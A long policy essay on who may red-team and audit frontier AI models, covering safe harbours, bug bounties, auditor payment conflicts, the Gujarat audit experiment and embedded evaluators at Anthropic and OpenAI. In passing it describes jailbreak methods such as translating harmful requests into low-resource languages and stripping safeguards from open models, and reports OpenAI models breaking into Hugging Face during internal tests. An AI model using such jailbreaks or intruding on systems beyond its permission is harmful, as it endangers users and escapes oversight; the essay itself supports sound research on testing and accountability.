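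A biosecurity group could supply evidence without being designated as a notified body. In October 2026 the notified body TÜV SÜD recognised test results from QuantPi, an AI testing specialist, according to lifePR's *TÜV SÜD and QuantPi are joining forces to ensure AI safety*. QuantPi measures how an AI system behaves, with statistical limits on the error, without access to the model's internals. The recognition concerns machinery, so it would not immediately bring work to a biosecurity group, but it shows how a specialist can contribute without running a whole assessment.

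The code of practice suits the non-profit best. Its staff could show the right expertise, and with good security it would meet the requirements when a developer approached it. But the developer might never do so, and even after a public call for applicants, it would not have to choose the best one.

A non-profit that evaluated a model for a provider would become a less attractive candidate for the AI Office, since contracts with any provider in the previous 12 months count against its independence. If the Commission applied this strictly, it would lose many of the people with the most experience of frontier models. A workable rule would exclude anyone who had recently worked for the provider under investigation and require everyone else to disclose their contracts. The non-profit could then evaluate a model for Google in the spring and an OpenAI model for the Commission in the autumn.

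## The case against restricting who may test AI systems

A small biosecurity non-profit can work in the EU's system only if a developer, a government or the Commission admits it. Opponents of approval schemes point out that anyone with an account can already test an AI product on general sale, and that many of the people who find flaws would never apply for approval. These opponents would protect everyone who tests in good faith and judge testers by their conduct.

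### Flaws that outsiders found

In January 2024 Reid Southen, a film artist, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus showed that the image generator Midjourney would produce close copies of scenes from well-known films. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024), which Southen co-wrote, reports that Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. The company also changed its terms of service to threaten people who did such research with suspension or legal action. Choosing auditors for their knowledge of machine learning would have ruled out a film artist, even though one was well placed to notice the copying.

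Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues also list flaws that academics found in released models. A group at Brown University, for example, translated harmful requests into languages with little text online, such as Zulu, and found that GPT-4 often answered them.

In October 2026 Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit that works to disrupt terrorist activity online, reported how more than 130 AI models responded to requests a terrorist might make. Three in five failed its test, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*. A model failed if it gave even one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject or scored below 90 out of 100. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 97, but a copy without its safeguards scored about 3. The group measured whether models provided what it asked for, not whether a terrorist could have used the answers, so its scores are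 better evidence about safeguards than about danger. Anyone can strip the safeguards from a small open model in minutes with free tools. A rule that only approved testers may examine such models would therefore restrict researchers without hindering attackers.

These cases do not prove that approved testers would have missed the flaws. The Brown researchers could have met most skill requirements. But Southen and Tech Against Terrorism brought knowledge of film and terrorism, while the Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act's annual audit rules call for experience with experts in frontier model safety.

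### Shared blind spots

Approved testers are likely to have similar training, follow the same standards and use the same question sets, so they will tend to miss the same things. Suppose, for illustration, that a fifth of a product's flaws lie in areas that no approved tester examines, and that each approved tester finds 80% of the rest. Three of them, working independently, would find about 79% of all the flaws. A fourth would raise this only to about 80%.

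Now suppose 200 outsiders also try the product, each with a 1% chance of finding any given flaw in the neglected areas. Together they would find about 87% of those flaws, raising the share of all flaws found to about 97%. Each outsider is a far worse tester than any approved one but looks in different places.

Outside researchers are not fully independent in practice. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues observe that many wait to see which methods others can use without punishment and then copy them, and that some choose milder topics because they fear the company's reaction. Outsiders also send in weak and duplicate reports, which take time to review. Still, companies themselves want variety in their testing. Victoria Westerhoff, who leads Microsoft's internal AI red team, told a workshop in October 2024 that her team brings in outside specialists for this reason, according to Freedom to Tinker,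 a Princeton blog.

Whoever keeps a list of approved testers can use it to exclude critics. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues report a strong impression among researchers that knowing OpenAI's staff helps people get into its access programmes, while applicants without connections may hear nothing. They base this on informal conversations among themselves and their colleagues. It does not show that any company meant to exclude critics, but a critic whose application goes unanswered is shut out whatever the company intended.

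### Safe harbours

Most developers' terms of service forbid the requests a red-teamer needs to make. A company can close the account of anyone who breaks these terms. In the United States it might also sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorised access to computers, or under section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which bans bypassing digital locks on copyrighted works.

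A safe harbour is a promise not to punish people who follow stated rules. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed a legal and a technical safe harbour in March 2024, and hundreds of people signed an open letter in support. Under the legal one, a company would treat good-faith research as authorised, waive terms that forbid it and agree not to sue. Under the technical one, it would try not to penalise researchers' accounts, and would hear appeals and reinstate anyone it had wrongly suspended. In return, researchers would avoid harming users, leave private data alone, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

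Under this scheme a tester needs nobody's permission in advance, and any dispute is about what the tester did, so it matters who decides. In 2024 Meta and Anthropic reserved "sole discretion" to judge whether a researcher had acted in good faith, which let them rule on their own critics. The proposal would end that discretion.

Judging conduct afterwards works for lawsuits but is harder for account access, because a company has to stop misuse as it happens. This year Anthropic cut off several users whose work resembled bioweapons research, including a scientist who wanted help with a grant proposal to modify the chikungunya virus. The company could not tell whether they meant harm, according to *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* in Tom's Guide. These users had hidden their location or purpose, so a safe harbour would not have covered them,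 but an honest red-teamer might send very similar requests.

Companies may also block users by mistake. In November a user claimed that OpenAI had banned them for using its coding tool to take apart the software in Samsung televisions, and an OpenAI engineer replied that such blocks were largely accidental, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Tools Restrict Users Trying to Remove Surveillance Ads*.

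To protect researchers from account suspension, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues suggest that universities and non-profits could vouch for them and take responsibility for any misuse. This would scale well, though they concede that it would work badly if companies chose only a few partners. It would also bring back a list of approved testers. They also suggest independent review of suspensions, which fits the case for open testing better because researchers without an institution can use it.

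### Coordinated flaw reporting

Researchers who are protected from punishment still need to know whom to tell about the flaws they find. Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, told the 2024 workshop that penetration testers have settled rules for disclosing their findings, while AI researchers mostly write a paper and put it online. The same attack often works on several companies' models, so telling only one developer leaves the others vulnerable.

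In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel summarise a remedy that a group of 34 authors proposed in 2025. Researchers would fill in a standard report that identifies the system, explains how to reproduce the flaw and, where possible, states how often the bad output occurs. A Disclosure Coordination Center would send the report to every affected company and publish it after a delay. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) adds that organisations could subscribe to topics, so that Meta, for example, would receive every report tagged with the name of one of its models.

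*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 existing reporting systems. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, only three systems let people report anonymously, and the team found little sign that developers shared reports with competitors. The team then built a form that has six required fields and can send one report to several developers and databases. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped shape it. Security researchers have tried early versions on real flaws, but nobody has yet measured whether the form produces more reports or faster fixes.

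### What companies and lawmakers have adopted

OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the 2024 proposal. Other companies were slower, and Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection.

In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), which runs reporting programmes for other companies, published a standard safe harbour for AI research. A company that adopts it agrees to exempt good-faith research on its own systems from conflicting terms, not to sue the researcher, and to speak up for the researcher if someone else sues. The *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* contains no promise about account suspensions, and the launch announcement named no company that had adopted it.

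The EU's code of practice gives stronger protection. Its signatories promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent external evaluators for testing a model or publishing what they find, as long as they follow certain rules. A signatory may normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. But these protections are for evaluators the developer has admitted, so they do little for a critic it turned away.

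Companies have been keener on bug bounties, which pay outsiders for the flaws they report. OpenAI opened a public safety bounty in March 2026. It covers text that hijacks a user's AI agent, for example, but only if the attack works at least half the time. An attack that worked one time in ten would not qualify, even though it would hijack about 100 agents if 1,000 read the page containing it.

OpenAI's public bounty also excludes jailbreaks. Researchers who want payment for finding ways round the company's biological safeguards must apply to a private programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement. In July OpenAI doubled that programme's top reward to $50,000. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 on similar terms. Its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) requires participants to get the company's consent before disclosing a jailbreak, even one it has already fixed. Developers therefore already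 choose who can take part in the best-paid public testing. They usually also choose who can join researcher access programmes, which offer free use of a released model or a deeper look at it.

*What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*, an August 2026 review by the advocacy project disclose.io, examined ten bills, four of them already law, in seven states. None contained a safe harbour for good-faith security research that uses a frontier model, and neither did the FRONTIER Act. Connecticut came closest by defining a cyberattack as unauthorised access, which excludes authorised tests. disclose.io fears that developers with a legal duty to guard against cyberattacks will refuse more requests from genuine researchers. Commercial AI providers' safeguards already blocked Hugging Face staff when they investigated the July break-in by OpenAI's models, so the staff switched to an open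 model on their own computers.

The US Copyright Office declined in 2024 to exempt AI research from section 1201. But it explained that jailbreak prompts, and new accounts opened after a ban, do not by themselves breach the section, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*. Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* reports that the head of the office attributed the harm to researchers to companies' control of their platforms, not to this law. Southen's case supports that view, since Midjourney could stop the research by closing an account, without suing.

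### What open testing cannot reach

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during internal tests, which no customer could have run or watched. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the evaluator METR proposes to investigate such incidents by reading transcripts, interviewing employees and studying the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour. Outsiders also cannot check whether a company follows its own safety framework or protects its models from theft. Letting anyone test AI systems therefore cannot replace the audits that Illinois requires.

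Some results are too dangerous to publish, such as a reliable way to extract weapons instructions, and some tests are crimes. Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to possess a tool made to generate child abuse images, though the offence was not in force when the Act passed. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* describes planned powers to name AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as authorised testers. In this case, approving testers allows more testing, because without approval hardly anyone could lawfully check whether a model makes such images.

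Secrecy makes it harder to correct mistakes. The US order in June that cut off foreign access to two Anthropic models reportedly rested on a claimed jailbreak. Katie Moussouris, a security researcher who says she was the only outside expert to read the report behind the claim, disputes that it was a jailbreak. According to Techzine's *'Fix this code'*, the model had refused to review faulty code for security problems but agreed to "fix" it, which she considers ordinary defensive work. More than a hundred security experts asked the government to reverse the order. Officials may have had other evidence, but more than one outside expert should have read the report before a decision of that size.

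### Open testing for public products, approval for confidential access

A compromise would let anyone test a product on general sale and require approval only for confidential access, where a careless or dishonest tester could leak secrets. This would keep most of the benefit of having many testers, but some cases would fall between the two categories and be hard to classify.

| What the tester wants to examine | Approval needed? | How a developer could shut out a critic |
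|---|---|---|
| A product on general sale | No | Close the account for "abuse" |
| A model whose weights anyone can download | No | End the licence; Meta's terms for Llama 2 allow this if someone uses the outputs in a copyright lawsuit |
| A model on sale only to vetted customers | Unclear | Keep the model in limited release |
| A public product with its safeguards off | Yes | Turn down the application |
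| Unreleased models, records and staff | Yes | Admit only friendly evaluators |

Models on limited release, such as Anthropic's Mythos, are the hardest case. If limited release counts as confidential, a developer could sell a powerful model to hundreds of firms and still choose everyone who tests it. A better rule would treat a model as public once a set number of outside organisations use it, and admit testers who pass the same security checks as customers.

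Developers can also use money and contracts to make a publishable finding confidential. A researcher who discovers a jailbreak in a public product and wants to be paid for it may have to join a private programme and give up the right to publish. Researchers should remain free to publish what they learned from a public product after a fixed delay, even if they later sign an agreement. Where the details are dangerous, they could publish how often the method works without describing it.

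A developer that suspends a tester of a product on general sale should have to give reasons and accept an independent appeal. For confidential access, someone other than the developer should decide who qualifies. Otherwise, the approval requirement will give developers a respectable excuse for refusing their critics. Lawmakers could start with the appeal, which needs no register or licensing office. They could add it to the safety frameworks that California already requires large developers to publish and that Illinois will require from January 2027.

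## Who chooses and pays the evaluator

Developers decide which evaluators may see their confidential models, and they often pay for the work. An evaluator with excellent staff, good security and an accreditation certificate can still have reasons to please the company it examines. Supporters of qualification rules therefore disagree about how much a qualification is worth under "auditee pays", the arrangement in which the audited company chooses and pays its auditor.

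Letting AI developers choose and pay their own evaluators makes the companies that create the risk pay for checking it, and it needs no new public body. Defenders also argue that evaluators have a reputation to protect, since nobody would value a clean report from an evaluator known for giving them too easily. But that works only if outsiders can tell a careful evaluator from a careless one, which is hard with AI.

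### How a developer can influence its evaluator

The most familiar pressure on an evaluator is the wish to be hired again. Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer pays an evaluator $1 million a year and normally has a 90% chance of renewing each year, for up to four more years. If a critical report cuts the chance of the next renewal to 60%, the evaluator loses about $1 million in expected fees, as much as it earns from the assessment. California's ban on result-based fees would not prevent this loss, because it is not written into any contract.

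Developers can also withdraw access. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who backed California's auditor laws, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators say they have to be careful because they want developers to let them back in. This pressure affects even evaluators that charge nothing, since nobody can examine an unreleased model without the developer's help.

Evaluators' staff may hope to work for a developer, or may already have done so. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, point out that former employees often still hold shares they cannot sell for some time. Even at an honest evaluator, the lead tester could lose money from an unfavourable report.

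Developers worry that evaluators will take secrets to rivals. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes one measure under discussion, which would bar evaluators working inside one developer from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets, but it would also make those evaluators more dependent on that developer.

A developer can also buy a stake in an evaluator, as happened with Scale AI. In February 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI, chose Scale as its first outside evaluator. Developers could volunteer to have Scale test their models with methods it had developed with the institute, and could share the results with the government. Scale's main business was preparing training data for AI developers, so it already sold to companies whose models it might test.

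In June 2025 Meta bought a 49% non-voting stake in Scale for about $14 billion and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead Meta's AI work. Wang kept a seat on Scale's board. Scale said it remained independent and would not give Meta its customers' data, but several large customers, including Google, moved to end their work with it. Although the stake gave Meta no formal say over test results, a rival would hesitate to give an unreleased model to a firm nearly half-owned by a competitor, and readers would have reason to doubt a good score for a Meta model.

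The EU already requires notified bodies to be independent of a provider's competitors. An approval scheme should also require a new review whenever an evaluator's ownership changes, because a check at appointment could not have caught a deal that came four months later.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on having auditees pay their auditors comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat. In 1996 the state's High Court introduced yearly environmental audits for plants likely to pollute heavily. Each plant hired and paid a private audit firm, which visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the plant and the state pollution board.

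The auditors already had to meet qualification rules. Each team had four members with degrees in fields such as chemistry or environmental engineering, and the board had to recertify it every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the board could decertify auditors whose reports it found inaccurate.

These rules had not produced honest audits. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, found that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $510) for an audit, while a thorough audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors were probably not taking all the required samples. Several of the most reputable auditors told the researchers that they had cut back or closed their audit business because accurate reports did not pay.

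The researchers worked with the pollution board on an experiment covering 473 plants, mostly in textiles. They randomly chose 233 plants to follow new rules in 2009 and 2010, and left the other 240 to hire and pay their auditors as before. The new rules made three changes:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
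- Technical staff from other institutions re-checked a random 20% of the auditors' visits, usually within days, by measuring the same pollutants again.

Auditors knew about the re-checks but in the first year faced no set penalty for failing them. In the second year their pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate third received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate third received 35,000.

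The researchers also re-checked plants under the old rules, so they could compare auditors' reports with the re-checks in both groups. The clearest example is soot and dust from boiler chimneys. Auditors hired by the plants placed 73% of readings in the narrow band just below the legal limit, but only 19% of the re-check readings fell there. Auditors under the new rules placed 39% of readings in that band, against 14% in the re-checks. The gap fell from 54 percentage points to 25, so the new rules roughly halved this kind of false reporting but did not end it.

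The plants then polluted less. About six months after the last audits, wastewater from plants under the new rules had an average biochemical oxygen demand (a measure of organic waste) of about 150 milligrams per litre, compared with about 300 at plants under the old rules. Soot and dust fell from more than 250 parts per million to less than 200, though the legal limit was 150. Plants probably cleaned up because they expected the board to act on accurate reports.

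A parallel trial supports the view that information alone does little. The researchers raised government inspections at some plants from about 1.4 a year to 3.1. Inspectors found more violations, but the board did not impose significantly more of the costly penalties, and pollution did not fall significantly.

The researchers changed how auditors were chosen, paid and checked all at once, so the results do not show how much each change contributed. The audit firms in the study were small and private, and the researchers suspect that larger, mostly non-profit auditors misreport less because they have more reputation to lose. The new rules cost an estimated $580 more per plant each year. The researchers valued the cleaner air and water at about $7,275 per plant, but this figure was too uncertain to show that the benefits exceeded the costs.

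### What carries over to a handful of developers

In Gujarat, certification and rotation did not keep environmental auditors honest while the plants they audited chose and paid them. AI schemes that check only an evaluator's credentials could fail in the same way. The case is weaker evidence about a well-known non-profit that publishes under its own name, because Gujarat's auditors sent their reports only to the plant and the state pollution board.

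Random assignment would protect AI evaluators less than it protected auditors in Gujarat because the AI market is so small. An audit team in Gujarat could have 15 clients, so losing one mattered little. If there were only six AI developers, each would matter much more to an evaluator, who would expect to be assigned to the same company again soon. Random assignment would still stop a developer from punishing a critical report by hiring someone else, but the developer could make the evaluator's next visit unpleasant.

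Re-checks would have to cover more of the audits. Checking 20% of six yearly audits means about one re-check a year, too few to rank evaluators by accuracy or to pay bonuses fairly. A central fund could instead pay for a second evaluator on every audit. This would add about $6 million a year, a small sum for companies of this size.

The second evaluator would also need a reliable way to compare its results with the first's. A technician in Gujarat could take another sample from the same chimney, but two careful teams may get different results from one AI model because they asked different questions. Duflo and colleagues mention another method from economic theory, in which an employer secretly puts $20 in a cash register to see whether the cashier reports it. They thought this impractical for pollution, because the regulator would have to ask plants to pollute more. It would be easier to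 test AI evaluators this way. A public body could arrange for a developer to include a model with a known fault, or a falsified log, in an evaluator's material. The evaluator would not know which item was planted, so it would have to take all of them seriously.

Gujarat's plants also had to be audited, though about three in ten failed to submit an audit. No American law yet requires an AI developer to give access to an evaluator it did not choose. Even if a fund paid evaluators and a lottery assigned them, the developer could still refuse them access.

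### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised assessors "employee-like access". Embedded evaluators work in the developer's offices, observe models during development and talk to staff. They get far more evidence than outsiders do, but they still depend on the company for access. The table compares four of the arrangements that followed.

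| Evaluator and host | Access | Control over publication | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, six staff, at Anthropic | About the same as Anthropic's own risk assessors, except for customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | No veto; Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance | METR's usual policy is to take no payment from developers |
| Faculty, part of Accenture, at Anthropic | Details unsettled when announced | Anthropic reserves the right to approve reports by evaluators new to it | Anthropic pays |
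| Apollo Research, six staff for four months, at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI supplies tools and computing power |
| Transluce, six weeks, at OpenAI | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts | OpenAI may ask for redactions; no results on models used only inside OpenAI | No payment; OpenAI covers computing costs |

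Anthropic decides which outside evaluators may publish criticism of it without its approval. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes a three-tier system in which METR, a non-profit, is the only evaluator in the top tier. METR gets more information than evaluators in the middle tier, but both may publish without approval. SecureBio, in the lowest tier, reviews only the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and needs permission to publish.

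METR may state publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted content, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Anthropic withholds the model architecture because it fears leaks from evaluators, who may also work for other companies. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that the embedded team may not share its work even with METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects. This protects secrets but makes it harder for METR to check its own team's conclusions.

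Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, though it concedes that the comparison is imperfect. The main difference is that a regulator sends the bank examiners, and the bank cannot remove them.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR had reviewed Anthropic's risk reports before its staff began working inside the company. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on non-public evidence, including answers to more than two dozen questions, a draft internal review and a version of a report that included five passages Anthropic had cut from the public version. METR tries to mark the conclusions that depend on such evidence so that readers know where they have to trust METR.

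Later reviews show how much private material can matter. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version expressed more uncertainty. Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public wording was defensible, but only someone who had read both versions could see how much uncertainty it left out.

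On 20 October METR published a review of Anthropic's conclusion that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* summarizes the review as questioning the method but affirming the low risk. METR agreed that the risk was low mainly because the models' abilities were limited, but called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples left out of the public version led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

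So an evaluator that depends on its host's permission can still publish an unwelcome finding. But this case was favourable, because METR has other sources of support and a reputation to protect, and Anthropic was willing to admit a likely critic. A developer with more to hide could choose a different evaluator.

### What happens when Anthropic pays

The agreement with Accenture raises the more common problem of a financial conflict of interest. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will test models and their safeguards.

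Accenture is also an integrator, which means it earns money installing AI for clients. In December 2025 it formed a business group with Anthropic and agreed to train about 30,000 of its staff on Claude. Accenture could therefore lose sales as well as evaluation fees if it wrote a harsh report on Claude's safety. Arthur Andersen was in a similar position when it audited Enron, since it also earned millions from consulting for the company.

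*Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that when Anthropic announced its funding of Faculty, it accepted that pooled or government funding would be better. Paying Faculty is reasonable as a stopgap, because waiting for such funding would have meant less testing. But Anthropic could already limit the harm to Faculty's independence by giving it the same right to publish that METR has.

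### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful actions. Transluce will assess the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests.

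Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers fix problems. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks much like contract work. He cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The work may well improve safety, but Goodfire is closer to a supplier than to an independent evaluator.

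Critics object that OpenAI controls who the assessors are, what they see and whom they speak to. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by Transluce, states that Transluce's access is not "employee-like". OpenAI screens Transluce's staff for security risks and conflicts of interest before approving them, and decides on any request for more access. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI also selects which of its employees Apollo may speak to. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal messages.

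OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to meet other employees. The company has some good reasons to want control, since a careless assessor could leak a model or a trade secret. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out rules on conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, so OpenAI has considered the dangers of staff moving between companies.

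Two of the restrictions on publication go further than secrecy requires. One is that Apollo may not publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This keeps rumours out of the report, but a company is least likely to confirm the most damaging remarks. Apollo may at least state that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

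Transluce is not allowed to publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though July's break-in at Hugging Face happened during internal tests. The full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can press the company to act, but the public will not learn what Transluce found in those models. OpenAI could let Transluce publish the type and seriousness of a problem without naming the model.

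As Mowshowitz observes, none of the pilots checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying that the assessments support its commitments under the White House accord. Apollo's work on monitoring fits part of the accord, but none of the pilots is an audit of the company's controls as a whole.

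### The dismissal of three researchers

On 9 October, five weeks before that announcement, OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, the company said they had broken its policies on sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job.

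According to Mowshowitz, all three had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in. Mother Jones reports that two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit spent only six days on site for that investigation. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human's. Investigators with so little time rely heavily on employees who can tell them where to look.

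The public record does not show whether OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals. Companies need rules on secrets, and an employee can break them while helping a legitimate evaluator. Still, the dismissals probably make other employees more cautious, as the three researchers said they feared. Apollo's terms add to the problem because Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts its team and is not on the approved list, so the employee knows that the company will find out.

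California's AB 1405 protects the auditor's own staff, but an evaluator also needs information from the developer's staff. An agreement with an evaluator should therefore list what the developer's employees may share and protect anyone who keeps to the list.

### Comparing the remedies

Disclosure is the easiest remedy. Transluce will use the AEF-1 checklist to report which of its requests for access OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Readers can then compare terms across developers, and a developer may avoid refusals that would look bad. But disclosure doesn't change the evaluator's incentives, and readers cannot easily tell how much to discount a report whose author hopes to be invited back.

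Bans on result-based fees are worth having, but they remove only the most direct pressure. Rotation goes further by limiting how long an evaluator can work for the same developer. Koivula and Tlaie recommend it, citing the rules for companies listed in the United Kingdom. Gujarat's three-year limit shows the weakness of rotation, since plants could replace one agreeable auditor with another. Evaluators also need months to learn how a developer works, and frequent changes would waste that time. A single three-year contract that the developer can neither renew nor end early would be better. In the earlier example, an evaluator on such terms would lose none of its $1 million by writing a critical report, though it might still want work from the same developer later.

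With a pooled fund, developers would not pay their evaluators directly. Koivula and Tlaie propose that each leading developer contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million a year. An independent non-profit would run the fund, choose the assessors and pay them. Six contributors would raise between $60 million and $300 million, enough for many audits at the prices in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists also favours pooling, to keep AI companies from shopping for evaluators the way bond issuers shopped for credit ratings before 2008.

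Koivula and Tlaie would have the Frontier Model Forum, which belongs to the developers, start the fund. If the developers also appointed the fund's managers, they would still be choosing their own evaluators, but jointly instead of separately.

Some evaluators refuse developers' money. AVERI, a non-profit that works on frontier audits, takes no cash from frontier companies or their executives, according to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). It does accept credits for using their models. That policy suits an organisation with generous donors, but donations are unlikely to pay for regular audits of every developer.

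Having a public body assign evaluators would stop developers from choosing their own, which a fund controlled by developers would not do. Anthropic has suggested random assignment for high-stakes cases, and the European Commission can already appoint its own experts. The political risk is that an administration could leave out evaluators it distrusts. A public lottery among everyone who meets the published criteria would limit this risk, provided officials could not rewrite the criteria to exclude a critic.

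In a September 2026 letter, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators urged developers to use evaluators who have full editorial control and who disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. They also suggested admitting several groups, each with the same access as the company's own safety staff. Having several groups would make it harder to silence any one of them, since the others could report that it had been shut out.

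Neither company has yet done all of this. Anthropic gives nearly all the access the letter asks for, but only to METR. OpenAI admitted four groups but gave each a different subject, so no group can easily check another's findings. OpenAI could ask two of them to examine the same models separately and publish before seeing each other's reports.

Lawmakers could combine the stronger remedies without running the audits themselves. Illinois, for example, could do this before its first mandatory audits begin in 2028. Developers would still pay, but through a fund, and the state would draw each auditor by lot from the firms that meet its competence test. A developer could reject one auditor for a stated security reason or conflict of interest, but would have to accept the next one drawn.

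## Whether approval raises quality or protects the firms already approved

Choosing auditors at random from firms that pass a competence test helps only if the test keeps bad auditors out. The test may instead mainly protect the firms that passed first from competition. Both effects make approved firms scarcer and let them charge more, so prices can't be used to tell which is stronger. That takes evidence about the quality of the work, most of which comes from older professions.

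### Two theories of entry rules

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof showed that sellers of good used cars can leave a market if buyers cannot tell which cars are good. Hayne Leland applied the idea to professions in *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing* (1979).

Suppose a buyer values a careful audit at $1 million and a careless one at $200,000. The careful audit costs $700,000 to carry out and the careless one $100,000. If half of all auditors are careful but buyers cannot tell which, a buyer will pay at most the average value, $600,000. That is less than a careful audit costs, so careful auditors leave the market. A rule that excluded the careless ones would bring them back and raise the gain from each audit, its value minus its cost, from $100,000 to $300,000.

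Leland found that minimum standards help most where buyers care a lot about quality and where good work costs little more than bad. He also warned that a profession allowed to set its own standard will often set it too high, because scarcity raises its members' earnings. In *Investment, Moral Hazard, and Occupational Licensing* (1986), Carl Shapiro argued that a licence requiring training helps buyers who want high quality but makes other buyers pay for training they do not want.

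George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) argues that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit, and that control over entry is one of the main things they want from it. An entry rule is worth a great deal to each established firm and costs each customer little, so the firms lobby and the customers do not.

Leland's argument assumes that buyers want quality but cannot see it. A developer legally required to buy an audit might choose a careless auditor over a careful one even if it could tell them apart. A minimum standard would then protect the public from the developer's choice, and developers would have a reason to lobby for a standard that any agreeable firm could meet.

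### What licences do to price, supply and quality

The most complete recent estimate comes from Kleiner and Soltas's *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (2022). American states often differ in which jobs need a licence. For example, Minnesota licenses dental assistants but Wisconsin does not. Kleiner and Soltas used survey data to find the share of workers who were licensed in each occupation and state. They then compared state-occupation pairs where that share was unusually high for both the state and the occupation with pairs where it was unusually low.

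Moving an occupation from wholly unlicensed to wholly licensed raised wages by 15% and hours per worker by 3%, but cut employment by 29%. This implies about 27% fewer total hours worked and 16% less spending on the occupation. Licensing also delayed young workers' entry by much longer than the extra schooling it required.

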